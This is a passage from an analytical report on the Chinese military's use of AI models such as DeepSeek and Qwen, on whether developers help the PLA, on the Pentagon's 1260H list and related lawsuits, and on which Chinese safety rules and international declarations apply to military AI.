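The notices also list only the seller, so if a dealer wins a contract for DJI drones or Unitree robots, the manufacturer will not appear among the PLA's suppliers.

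## Are the leading model developers involved?

Reports that link DeepSeek or Alibaba to the PLA often merge three claims: that the PLA uses a company's model, that the company helps it do so, and that the state told the company to help. Evidence that the PLA uses a model does not establish that the company helped or was told to, because anyone can download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1.

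American models have reached the PLA in the same way. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities published a study in which they adapted Meta's Llama 13B for military intelligence work. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the study and concludes that the PLA and its suppliers have very likely used OpenAI models too. This does not mean Meta or OpenAI helped them. Help from DeepSeek is more plausible because it is a Chinese company subject to Chinese law, but a PLA unit still doesn't need DeepSeek's permission to use its model.

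### DeepSeek and Qwen in military documents

The most widely cited evidence comes from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found that dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, the supplier the PLA later banned for false bidding documents. Its defence contracts were all for AI hardware, so a "DeepSeek contract" may largely be for servers that can run the model.

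Reuters published its own review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records in the same week (carried by The Jerusalem Post, 2025). Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

McFaul and Bresnick describe what buyers wanted. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for software to control a group of unmanned vehicles and for help with propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a system for cyber training, including attack exercises, that could work with "DeepSeek and other large models". The laboratory that asked for 16 Nvidia chips in May 2025 planned to run DeepSeek and Qwen models on them for research on electromagnetic and infrared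 modelling.

Recorded Future, which looked at military intelligence, thinks the PLA and its suppliers have very likely built intelligence tools on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company. It is slightly less sure that the PLA itself uses DeepSeek for intelligence, rating this as likely. That judgement relies on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek model for analysing public information. Recorded Future warns that sellers of such tools have a reason to exaggerate.

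Defence conglomerates have also advertised their use of DeepSeek. In February 2025 Norinco, which makes weapons for the ground forces, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that it said could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A senior official at an aircraft design institute in Shenyang, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

PLA researchers have practical reasons to prefer DeepSeek. They say it needs less computing power than comparable models and runs on Huawei chips, which matters to a military that wants to rely less on American hardware. Others doubt that it is reliable enough. DeepSeek was also the best-known Chinese model in 2025, so some buyers may have named it because they knew the brand.

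### Why the counts differ

Jamestown's count of "dozens" of tenders and Reuters' count of a "dozen" are compatible. Sunny Cheung, who co-wrote Jamestown's report, examined several hundred tenders from six months of 2025. Reuters counted only those its reporters had seen, and they could not verify everything in Jamestown's collection. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication.

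McFaul and Bresnick cover three years of documents but do not give a total for DeepSeek, because their full study of language models was still to come. Recorded Future combines tenders with patents, military journals and company publicity, and it estimates how likely a use is rather than counting notices. Because the methods differ, a small figure from one group does not refute a larger one from another.

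Researchers may also count different things, since one purchase can produce several notices. The unit in Anhui wanted a system that worked with DeepSeek among other models, which is a weaker requirement than being built on DeepSeek, so a strict count might leave that request out.

It is hard to tell how much of the PLA's purchasing the DeepSeek notices represent. They are a tiny share of all notices, since the procurement platform posts around 25,000 a day according to Cheung and Lau, but most of the PLA's purchases have nothing to do with AI. A better comparison is with the more than 9,000 AI-related requests that Probasco and colleagues collected for 2023 and 2024, or roughly 2,250 every six months. If that rate held in 2025, dozens of DeepSeek notices would be a few per cent of the AI requests. This is only a rough guide because the two teams collected their documents differently.

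The large gap between DeepSeek and Qwen in the Reuters sample may also mislead, because an integrator can use Qwen in a product without the buyer asking for it, and the tender would not mention Alibaba. The documents show which models the PLA asks for by name, which may differ from the models it runs.

### What a tender or a patent proves

A tender proves only that a military unit wanted something on a particular date. For example, the August 2025 request shows that a PLA unit thought a DeepSeek model could help with translation and flight paths, but not that the unit got such a system or that the system worked.

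A patent application is weaker evidence of use, because applicants don't have to show that anyone has built the method they want to protect. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms respond to small, slow, low-flying targets such as other drones. The application shows that its researchers were working on the problem. The Jerusalem Post cautions that patents do not necessarily indicate working technology, and reports that Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

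Claims about performance need even more care. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The repeated 48 looks more like promotion than measurement, and the researchers' summary does not show that the system's assessments were any good.

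The combined evidence for military use of DeepSeek is strong. Buyers, suppliers, universities and arms makers all describe it, they had different reasons for doing so, and several groups of researchers found their documents. At least one of the projects they describe has probably led to a working system. The evidence that combat units use DeepSeek is much weaker, because most of the known projects are requests, experiments or office tools.

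### Do the developers help?

A developer could help the PLA by sending engineers to install a model, retraining a model on military data, providing access through its own cloud service, or handing over an unreleased model. Unlike publishing an open-weight model, each of these would require the developer's staff to do something for a particular customer.

A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported Chinese military and intelligence work and would probably go on doing so. Reuters' account includes no evidence from the department and does not specify what the support was. American officials may have intelligence that they cannot publish. They may also be using "support" loosely enough to include releasing a useful model. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, but its silence is weak evidence because a Chinese company has reasons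 not to discuss the PLA whether or not the accusation is true.

The procurement record suggests that the PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's direct help. Private integrators won most of the contracts Jamestown found, and they are paid to install and adapt the models, work that DeepSeek might otherwise do. If an integrator asked DeepSeek for technical advice, DeepSeek might not learn who the final customer was. None of the published reviews identifies a PLA contract with DeepSeek itself.

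Military use of a developer's cloud services would be stronger evidence of its involvement, because a cloud company has to give each customer an account and usually knows who pays. McFaul and Bresnick found several PLA requests for cloud computing, though most of the chip purchases they reviewed were for the PLA's own premises. They do not name Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, as the supplier in any of these cases.

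In November 2025, the White House made a more specific accusation against Alibaba, claiming that it gave technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. The Financial Times reported the claim, and Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian news summary, repeated it. Alibaba also allegedly gave the Chinese government and military access to customer data, including internet addresses, payment records and details of AI services. A PLA unit could not get this by downloading Qwen, so if the accusation is true, the company itself helped the military.

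The public evidence that Alibaba gave data to the PLA consists of press reports of what the White House said. These reports do not show whether Alibaba offered the data or handed it over on demand. China's intelligence law would allow the PLA's intelligence bodies to ask for it. Alibaba says it has no military ties.

### The legal test for the Pentagon's list

The best-known US action against Alibaba and Baidu is their addition to the 1260H list. Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to identify "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The legal test is much broader than that name suggests, and a company can meet it without selling to the PLA.

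To qualify for the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, a company must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that it must also either be owned by, controlled by, affiliated with or working on behalf of certain Chinese military, security or government bodies, or be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company can qualify as a contributor through affiliation with the PLA, the arms-industry regulator SASTIND or the industry ministry, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). Receiving certain state assistance or being based in a military-civil fusion zone can also count.

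None of these grounds requires the Pentagon to show that the PLA has used a company's products, so a listing is poor evidence that the PLA uses the company's AI models.

The Pentagon published its latest update to the 1260H list on 8 June 2026, adding 65 entities, counting subsidiaries, and removing ten. The list grew from 134 entities to 188, according to Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026), with Alibaba, Baidu and Unitree among the additions. Tencent had been on it since January 2025.

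The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives short reasons for each entry. Several refer to SASAC, the State Council commission that supervises state-owned companies.

| Company | Link to the state | Reason for "fusion contributor" status |
|---|---|---|
| Norinco | SASAC owns and controls it; affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA | Affiliated with SASAC |
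| Hikvision (surveillance cameras) | SASAC indirectly owns it; affiliated with the PLA | State funding through "Single Champion" status |
| Unitree | SASAC indirectly owns it and has an indirect affiliation with it | State assistance through "Little Giant" status |
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with the industry ministry |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with the industry ministry |

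The Pentagon's entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the company's name. They do not mention a PLA contract, an AI model or any affiliation with the PLA, although the Pentagon claims such an affiliation for Norinco, Hikvision and several others. This suggests that the Pentagon had no unclassified evidence that Alibaba or Baidu was affiliated with the PLA, or did not think it needed any.

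The notice also does not explain what "affiliated" means in their case. American legislators have a reason to be suspicious of companies close to the industry ministry, because it is responsible for the arms industry. But its civilian duties are so broad that almost any large Chinese technology company deals with it. If ordinary dealings counted as affiliation, the Pentagon could list much of the sector. The notice does not describe a closer tie, such as a joint defence project, which would be better evidence.

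The timing of the update shows the influence of politics. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in October 2025 that Alibaba and Baidu met the test, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’* (2025). The Pentagon posted a new list in February 2026 and withdrew it almost at once without explanation. It then waited until June to publish the update, a few weeks after President Trump met Xi in Beijing. The February version left out two Chinese memory-chip makers that were back on the list in June. The companies' military ties are unlikely to have changed much in those four months.

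The list matters more to companies than it used to. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, except for components. Alibaba says it does no business related to US military procurement. The company faces a greater risk that customers and investors will treat the listing as a warning, or that further restrictions will follow.

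### What the companies and China have said

Alibaba and Baidu reject the designation. Alibaba says it is "not a Chinese military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to Ynet. Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless". Telecompaper's *Baidu rejects U.S. 'Chinese Military Company' designation as unjustified* reports that Baidu also denies that the Chinese military owns or controls it, and denies contributing to military-civil fusion for the defence industry. Tencent said it intended to challenge its listing.

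Alibaba says it tried to persuade the Pentagon before June. After the list appeared briefly in February, the company presented evidence, answered questions and sent a written response, but got no reply, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. It says it learned of the final decision from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

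These denials concern the companies' ownership, purpose and customers. Alibaba argues in its lawsuit that its products are for retail, logistics and business technology, and that nobody on its board has a military affiliation. That could all be true while a PLA laboratory runs a downloaded copy of Qwen, and Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about military use of the model. Its denial is therefore weak evidence about whether the military uses Qwen, and more relevant to whether Alibaba helps the military.

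The Chinese government has defended the companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, called the list discriminatory and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese businesses. On 22 June the commerce and finance ministries announced export control and procurement restrictions on a total of 56 US entities. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes these as a likely response to the list. Beijing's support does not show whether the accusations are true, since it would have reason to object to any listing that hurt a major company, accurate or not.

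### What the courts have decided

Several companies have challenged the list in court, and the rulings since June show that some of the Pentagon's public evidence is weak. None of those rulings has settled whether Alibaba belongs on the list.

WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company, has had the clearest success in challenging its designation by the Pentagon. The Pentagon said that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi and that the company had indirect affiliations with SASTIND and the PLA. A federal judge blocked the designation on 7 August after finding each reason factually deficient, as National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026) explains. The Pentagon had cited a 5.32 per cent stake held by a state-owned aircraft maker's fund, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund owned about 0.001 per cent of the company.

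CNA's *Wuxi Apptec removed from Pentagon list of chinese military companies* reports that the Pentagon removed WuXi from the list on 9 November. The judge's order is preliminary, and the Pentagon may list the company again on better evidence. WuXi does not develop AI models, but its case is relevant to Alibaba and Baidu because the Pentagon relies on state affiliations against all three. If the Pentagon made similar mistakes about Alibaba, a court might reach the same result.

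The Pentagon may, however, hold evidence against Alibaba and Baidu that the public cannot see. DJI, the drone maker, went to court over the Pentagon's claim that it contributes to China's defence industry. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, everything under the heading for that claim was blacked out. The trial judge upheld the claim without reading the classified version, so on 14 August an appeals court sent the case back to him, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

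The appeals court rejected DJI's other arguments. It accepted that DJI had knowingly received state assistance through its status as a national technology centre, which brings subsidies and tax advantages. This shows how far a listing can rest on industrial policy. DJI remains on the list, and even a win in this case would not affect its June 2026 listing, which was made on different grounds.

Alibaba sued in June 2026 in San Jose, California. Its one success so far concerns lobbying. Another US law stops the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed company, and all of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew after the listing. Judge Eumi Lee first temporarily barred the Pentagon from applying this rule to Alibaba, as reported in Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*, and on 26 October she granted a preliminary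 injunction against it. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* reports that Alibaba stays on the list.

The judge declined to overturn the listing itself before examining the Pentagon's administrative record, according to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026). That record could be the best new evidence on Alibaba for some time. It should show what the Pentagon meant by affiliation and whether it considered Qwen, although parts may stay secret. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD have also sued over the lobbying rule. Earlier, the smartphone maker Xiaomi and AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, had their military labels removed after suing.

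If a company successfully challenges its place on the Pentagon's list, the court has found that the Pentagon failed to justify its decision, but not that the PLA never uses the company's products. The tenders that mention Qwen will still exist even if Alibaba is removed from the list.

### Were the developers told to help?

There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has ordered a leading model developer to work for the PLA. The American accusations do not clearly include this claim either. The State Department said that DeepSeek had helped "willingly", which suggests it was not compelled. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu because of their affiliations, and a company can be affiliated with a ministry without receiving instructions about military work.

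Cheung and Lau think military-civil fusion made the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek inevitable, and they see the company moving closer to the party-state. Their view of DeepSeek's political surroundings is reasonable, but a popular open-weight model would probably have reached the PLA without any fusion policy. The PLA's use of Llama supports this, since Meta released that model without any such policy behind it.

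A secret order remains possible, but it would be most useful if the PLA needed something it could not download, such as an unreleased model or a team of specialists. Most of the published requests for DeepSeek are for work that an integrator could do with the public version.

### The evidence for each developer

The evidence of military involvement varies widely between the companies, and the Pentagon's list is a poor guide to it. DeepSeek has the most documented military use, yet neither it nor Zhipu is among the companies the Pentagon added in June. The list covers only companies that operate in the United States, so their absence from the additions does not show that they lack military ties. The Pentagon also removed ten entities in June because they did not operate in the United States, regardless of their military ties.

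| Developer | Evidence that the PLA uses its models | Evidence that the developer helps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Strong for requests and experiments, limited for operations | Weak: a State Department claim without published proof |
| Alibaba | Moderate: a few documents name Qwen | Weak: a White House claim about customer data; Alibaba denies military ties |
| Zhipu | Limited: mainly Recorded Future's judgement | Weak: a US export listing |
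| Baidu | Little in these reviews | Weak: a listing based on state affiliations, which Baidu disputes |
| Tencent | Little in these reviews | Weak: a listing that Tencent said it would challenge |
| iFlytek | Moderate: PLA requests name its models | Moderate: a former subsidiary with continuing links sells to the PLA |

Alibaba's grade for use is lower than DeepSeek's because few documents mention Qwen. Reuters found one, and McFaul and Bresnick describe the laboratory that wanted to run Qwen on Nvidia chips. These may be the same purchase. Recorded Future's judgement adds some support. Qwen is a popular open-weight family, so more examples would not be surprising.

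Zhipu is on a different US list, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu rejected the decision. The accusation is closer to military work than the affiliations the Pentagon cites for Baidu, but the listing is an official judgement and does not by itself document a sale or a joint project. Recorded Future says the PLA or its suppliers have very likely used Zhipu's models, but they could have done so without Zhipu's involvement.

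Baidu and Tencent are harder to assess. The reviews do not single out their models, though McFaul and Bresnick say their list of developers is incomplete, and Recorded Future says the same of its own. Models that customers mainly use through the developer's own service may also appear less often in tenders for software on military premises. If the PLA did use such a service, the company running it would be more likely to know than a developer whose model the PLA had downloaded.

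The strongest evidence of a developer's involvement concerns iFlytek, which gets less attention abroad than DeepSeek. The PLA has named iFlytek's models in requests, and iFlytek's former subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, often supplies the PLA. But this does not establish that iFlytek itself did any of the work, or that the products iFlytek Digital sold contained iFlytek's current models.

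## Which safety rules apply once the work is military?

When a civilian lab in China takes a military customer, its computers, data and public products stay under the same civilian regulators. Most of the civilian safety rules do not apply to the product it builds for the PLA, because they either leave military matters to the CMC or do not cover them at all. Little of what the CMC requires instead is public.

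### Where the civilian rules stop

The Data Security Law of 2021 has a typical military exclusion. Article 54 leaves the Central Military Commission (CMC) to write separate measures to protect military data, which it must do "in accordance with this Law". The quoted words appear both in the text posted online by Asia Growth Partners, a business advisory firm, and in the official English version on the Cyber Policy Portal. On paper, the CMC therefore cannot ignore the law's general principles, but no civilian agency has an obvious way to check that it follows them.

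The law does not define military data. The navy's own sonar recordings surely qualify. It is less clear whether satellite photographs of ships become military data when a lab buys them from a commercial company and uses them to train a model for the navy.

The National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) is the amended version of a 2016 law and took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 79 leaves the CMC to "separately regulate the security protection of military networks". The article does not require the CMC to follow the rest of the law, so the CMC has more discretion here than it has over data. The 2025 amendments added AI to the law for the first time. In Article 20 the state promises to improve ethical norms for AI and to strengthen risk assessment and supervision, but the article assigns labs no specific task.

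The two laws treat state secrets differently. Under Article 78 of the Cybersecurity Law, anyone who runs a network containing state secrets must follow both that law and the secrecy rules. Article 53 of the Data Security Law applies the secrecy rules to secret data, but without the word "also", which appears in the article's next sentence, on statistics, archives and personal information. The secrecy rules may therefore replace the Data Security Law for classified data instead of adding to it. This reading depends on one word, though, and officials may not read the article so strictly.

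Losing these two laws matters less for AI safety than it might seem, because they protect data and networks against theft, leaks and tampering. A lab could meet their requirements with a model that mistakes fishing boats for warships. The lab must manage the security of its data from collection to disclosure, train its staff, fix weaknesses and report incidents. If it handles "important data", it must also send regular risk assessments to the authorities. Fines for neglecting these duties start at 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) and can reach 2 million yuan in serious cases.

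The 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to regulating how a model behaves, since they require a security assessment of public services that could sway opinion. But Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, as translated in AGORA, a database of AI laws, does not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in mainland China. A planning tool for a naval staff therefore falls outside the rules without a military exemption, as does a bank's internal assistant.

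*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a general AI law drafted by legal scholars, proposes a much broader exclusion. Its Article 95 would leave the "military development and utilization of AI" to the CMC. This exclusion covers an activity, whoever carries it out, so a private lab would fall outside the law whenever it built something for the PLA.

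That would remove some substantial duties. Developers of general-purpose AI would have to align their models with human values, assess their safety regularly and report the results to the regulator. Developers and providers would also have to arrange human supervision. However, the draft also exempts scientific research and free open-source AI, so the developer of a free open-weight model might escape many of these duties even for civilian use. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists the draft as an unenacted proposal. It is useful mainly as a sign that Chinese legal scholars, like the legislators before them, take the CMC's separate authority for granted.

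### Ethics review, a partial exception

The rules on research ethics are different because a military body helped to issue them. Ten organisations signed the notice of 7 September 2023 that introduced them, and the Shanghai government's copy lists the CMC's Science and Technology Commission last. The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the text.

It is not clear what the CMC body's signature commits the PLA to. The notice is addressed to provincial departments, State Council departments and "relevant units", but not explicitly to the armed forces. The PLA may intend to apply the rules to its own research, or it may have signed only because civilian universities do defence work and it wanted a say in how they review that work.

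The rules for civilian labs are more definite. Article 4 of the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, in South China Normal University's copy, makes universities, research institutes and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. It also says that an organisation doing AI research in an ethically sensitive field should set up an ethics committee. According to the summary that accompanies the English translation, the topics that need review include "highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger human life" and AI models that can manipulate public opinion.

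Some of the PLA's purchases seem to fit these descriptions closely. A university that wrote target-selection software for a drone would be working on an autonomous system that could kill people, and a company that built the multilingual library of fake videos one unit wanted would be working on manipulating opinion.

Article 3 does not exempt such projects. When a project involves national security, state secrets or other sensitive matters, the article requires those responsible to follow the relevant laws and rules. The wording allows a university to read this either as permission for a closed review by committee members with security clearance or as a reason for a much lighter review.

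The committee is also weak because the institution under review appoints and funds it. A committee at a university that wants more defence contracts would need some courage to block one. If it did, or approved a project with conditions, the secrecy rules could keep the decision from the public. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to learn, for example, whether any committee examined East China Normal University's software for unmanned vehicles.

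### Does the lab's own research stay covered?

A lab's computers do not become a military network, or its files military data, just because the lab has a military customer. Each set of rules applies roughly as follows.

| Rules | Status | What the military exclusion covers | A lab's own research for a PLA customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law | In force since September 2021 | Protection of military data | Covered, unless the data are military or secret |
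| Cybersecurity Law | Amended version in force since January 2026 | Protection of military networks | Covered on the lab's own network |
| Generative AI measures | In force since 2023 | No exclusion needed, because they apply only to public services | Not covered |
| Ethics review measures | Trial version, 2023 | No exemption for national security work in Article 3 | Covered if the topic is sensitive |
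| Scholars' draft AI law | Not enacted | Military development and use of AI | Would not be covered |

Suppose the private lab in Chengdu agrees to build the planning tool that a naval institute approached it about, and trains the model on its own servers with data it already has. The lab must protect the network, keep the logs for at least six months and deal with any break-in, as it would for a civilian customer. If the topic counts as sensitive, the lab's ethics committee should review the project.

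The lab does not need to put the naval version through the security assessment for public services. If it also runs a public chatbot on the same underlying model, that chatbot does need the assessment, and the navy would benefit indirectly from any faults the lab found and fixed. But the assessment covers what a chatbot might tell the public, and nothing in AGORA's text suggests that it would also test advice on where to send a submarine.

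Once the lab copies the model onto a naval network, the CMC decides how to secure that network, and the navy's staff decide who may use the model and for what. If the institute gives the lab naval data for further training, that data probably falls under the CMC's measures or the secrecy rules, even while it is stored on the lab's servers.

If the lab discovers faults after the sale, it could face conflicting duties. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law obliges the provider of a network product to fix security defects, inform users promptly and report the defects to the authorities. The lab could easily tell the navy, but reporting to a civilian regulator might reveal what the navy had bought, which the lab's contract or the secrecy rules may forbid. The law does not specify which duty comes first. Article 24 also concerns security defects, so a model that gives consistently poor tactical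 advice might not trigger it.

When a model is open-weight, the developer has less to do and more is left to the buyer. If an integrator downloads the model and adapts it for the navy, the integrator has the duties that come with its own network and research, while the original developer has no military project to review.

### What the CMC requires instead

The measures on military data that Article 54 calls for do not appear to be public. The CMC may well have written them and distributed them only inside the armed forces. A company that signs a contract may also see requirements that its competitors and foreign researchers cannot.

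More is known about how the PLA tests equipment. Regulations that Xi signed as CMC chairman took effect in February 2022. In outline, testers first measure a system's performance, then try it under conditions close to combat, and continue to assess it after units receive it. The PLA also has its own standards for developing and testing software, in the same GJB series as the quality standard for suppliers.

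These procedures suit a radar better than a language model. A radar that detects a given aircraft at 200 kilometres should do so again the next day. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and a small change in wording can alter its advice. Testers would need to repeat each question many times and agree beforehand what error rate is acceptable. It is unclear whether the CMC has given them instructions for this.

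Many AI purchases may also escape the full sequence, which is meant for equipment that the PLA intends to issue to its units. A prototype that one institute orders, receives and accepts within six months is not that kind of equipment. The institute can probably test it as much or as little as it likes, so long as the supplier has met the specification. If staff find the prototype useful and keep running it, it could influence real decisions without going through an operational trial. This is an inference from the PLA's short deadlines, and internal rules may forbid it.

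The closest thing to a public military rule on research ethics is the set of measures that the CMC's Science and Technology Commission signed with the civilian bodies.

A supplier's most practical safety duties therefore probably come from its contract. The buyer can, but need not, specify an error rate, require a test on unfamiliar data or insist that a person approve every recommendation. The public notices rarely contain enough detail to show which buyers set such requirements, and two units buying similar software could set different standards.

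### What PLA researchers worry about

PLA researchers have been fairly open about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau describe several papers by military and defence-industry researchers. Most of these researchers want the PLA to use the models, so their criticism is more persuasive because they have little to gain from exaggerating the problems.

A group at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered which DeepSeek model could run on small unmanned vehicles. The group thought R1, the company's reasoning model, was too large and preferred V3, but found that V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". This presumably means V3 proposed attacking things that a careful officer would have left alone, or using more force than the situation needed.

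DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters, so V3 is not the smaller model. The comparison may refer to reduced versions, or the names may have been mixed up, so it is hard to tell exactly which model gave the aggressive advice, and another team would struggle to repeat the test.

Defence research institutes complained that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Military networks are under stress when they matter most, because an enemy will try to jam them. If a model recommends one target on a good connection and another on a bad one, a commander cannot rely on how it performed in training. Investigators would also struggle to work out why it made a fatal mistake.

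The institutes also criticised the small number of tests. If a model makes no mistakes in 20 trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Bringing that figure down to 1 per cent would take about 300 trials without a mistake, in situations that resemble real operations. A unit with a three-month deadline might not have the time or staff to run them.

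Other authors worry that because officers cannot fully check a large model's reasoning, people may gradually stop supervising it, and it will be harder to establish who was responsible for a death. They also fear that publicly available code and parameters will help an enemy find weaknesses, manipulate the model or extract data from it.

Four researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have proposed a three-layer safeguard: federated verification, watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Cheung and Lau do not explain how the layers would work, but the terms have fairly common meanings. In federated verification, several sites would check the system without pooling their data. Watermarks are hidden marks that help trace where a model or its output came from. Multifactor authentication requires users to prove their identity in more than one way.

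These are sensible defences against theft and sabotage, but they would not stop an unaltered model from giving an authorised officer bad advice. The over-aggressive target assignments came from the model itself, so fixing them would require better training, more testing or closer human supervision. The proposal is mainly about the risks of open code and much less about the risk that the model is wrong.

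Several institutions want people to keep authority over the system, and want military-grade testing to confirm DeepSeek's claimed advantages first. This may be hard to reconcile with the speed that other researchers value in the technology. No officer could review more than a handful of the scenarios that the team in Xi'an claimed its system could assess in 48 seconds. An officer could approve or reject the final recommendation, but would have to take most of the analysis on trust.

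These papers appeared in journals and at a conference, and procurement officers are free to ignore them. But they show that specialists inside the system know about the main technical risks, so if a unit fields an unreliable model, ignorance is probably not the only reason.

### Who answers for a wrong decision?

Zhu Qichao, a Chinese scholar of military technology, raised this question in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, in February 2025. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article that translates part of his text, calls him a professor at Peking University. This is probably a mistake, because a 2019 book review he wrote with Long Kun, published in a journal on Peking University's website, lists him as the head of an institute for national security and military strategy at the National University of Defense Technology. He could have moved since then, but if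 he was still there in 2025, his article came from inside the PLA's university system and is better evidence of military thinking than a civilian professor's would be.

Zhu asks whether an AI system that makes a bad decision should be held responsible as an independent entity, or whether it is a tool whose human operators are wholly or partly liable. He leans towards human responsibility, because people design the programs that limit what the system can do. But he accepts that a system may exceed those limits, and he thinks blame is still hard to assign when it does.

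Zhu connects the problem to a change in the soldier's role, from being "in the loop", where the weapon cannot act until a person decides, to being "on the loop", where the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. He calls keeping weapons within human ethics when they operate independently one of the greatest challenges in the field, but he does not propose that the PLA stop the shift.

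ChinaTalk takes the article's appearance in People's Daily as a good sign that decision-makers regard the matter as open. The newspaper is careful about what it prints on military subjects, so the topic was at least acceptable. But one opinion piece cannot show what the CMC thinks, and the leadership may let scholars discuss a question it has already settled in private. Zhu had also written about the subject before. In 2019 he and Long reviewed a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre, and identified its central question as whether machines should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

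The translated passages discuss operators and designers in general terms, but not the company that supplied the software. A lab might hope that its responsibility ends when the PLA accepts the product, but the PLA might answer that the lab designed the algorithm and should have known its limits. Ordinary contract rules would probably decide who pays for a faulty product, but they would not settle who is to blame for a wrongful death. The scholars' draft AI law has detailed articles on liability, but it excludes military AI.

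### What China has declared abroad

China's government has been discussing limits on military AI at the UN for years. On 13 December 2021 its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a review conference of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, as Zhu Rongsheng (2021) of Tsinghua University's security centre recounts. The paper made recommendations to all governments but created no obligations for the PLA.

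In a working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, China was more specific about which weapons it would not accept. It listed five characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- It carries out its whole task without human intervention or control.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
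- It learns by itself and can expand its abilities beyond human expectations.

On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. A drone swarm that chooses its own targets would be acceptable if its operators could switch it off. So would a weapon that nobody could stop but that attacked only tanks. Few generals would want a weapon that met the full definition, because it would endanger their own troops, so a ban based on this definition would restrict the PLA very little.

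China's working paper sets conditions for acceptable weapons, which should remain under human control and comply with the laws of war. But the paper is a negotiating position and binds nobody, including China. Its conditions also cover only weapons, so software that drafts an operational plan or ranks targets for an officer would fall outside them, although its output could lead to just as many deaths.

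China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so Article 36 requires it to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon it develops or acquires. The duty also covers new "means or methods of warfare", which might include some decision-support software, though lawyers disagree about how much. China need not publish its findings, and the treaty gives a lab that supplies part of a weapon no right to see or demand a review.

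The statement on nuclear weapons is narrower. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it has no inspection system. It also covers only the decision, so a model could help analyse radar warnings or recommend a response without contradicting the statement, as long as a person gave the order. The statement does not cover conventional weapons, which account for nearly all the AI purchases that outsiders can see.

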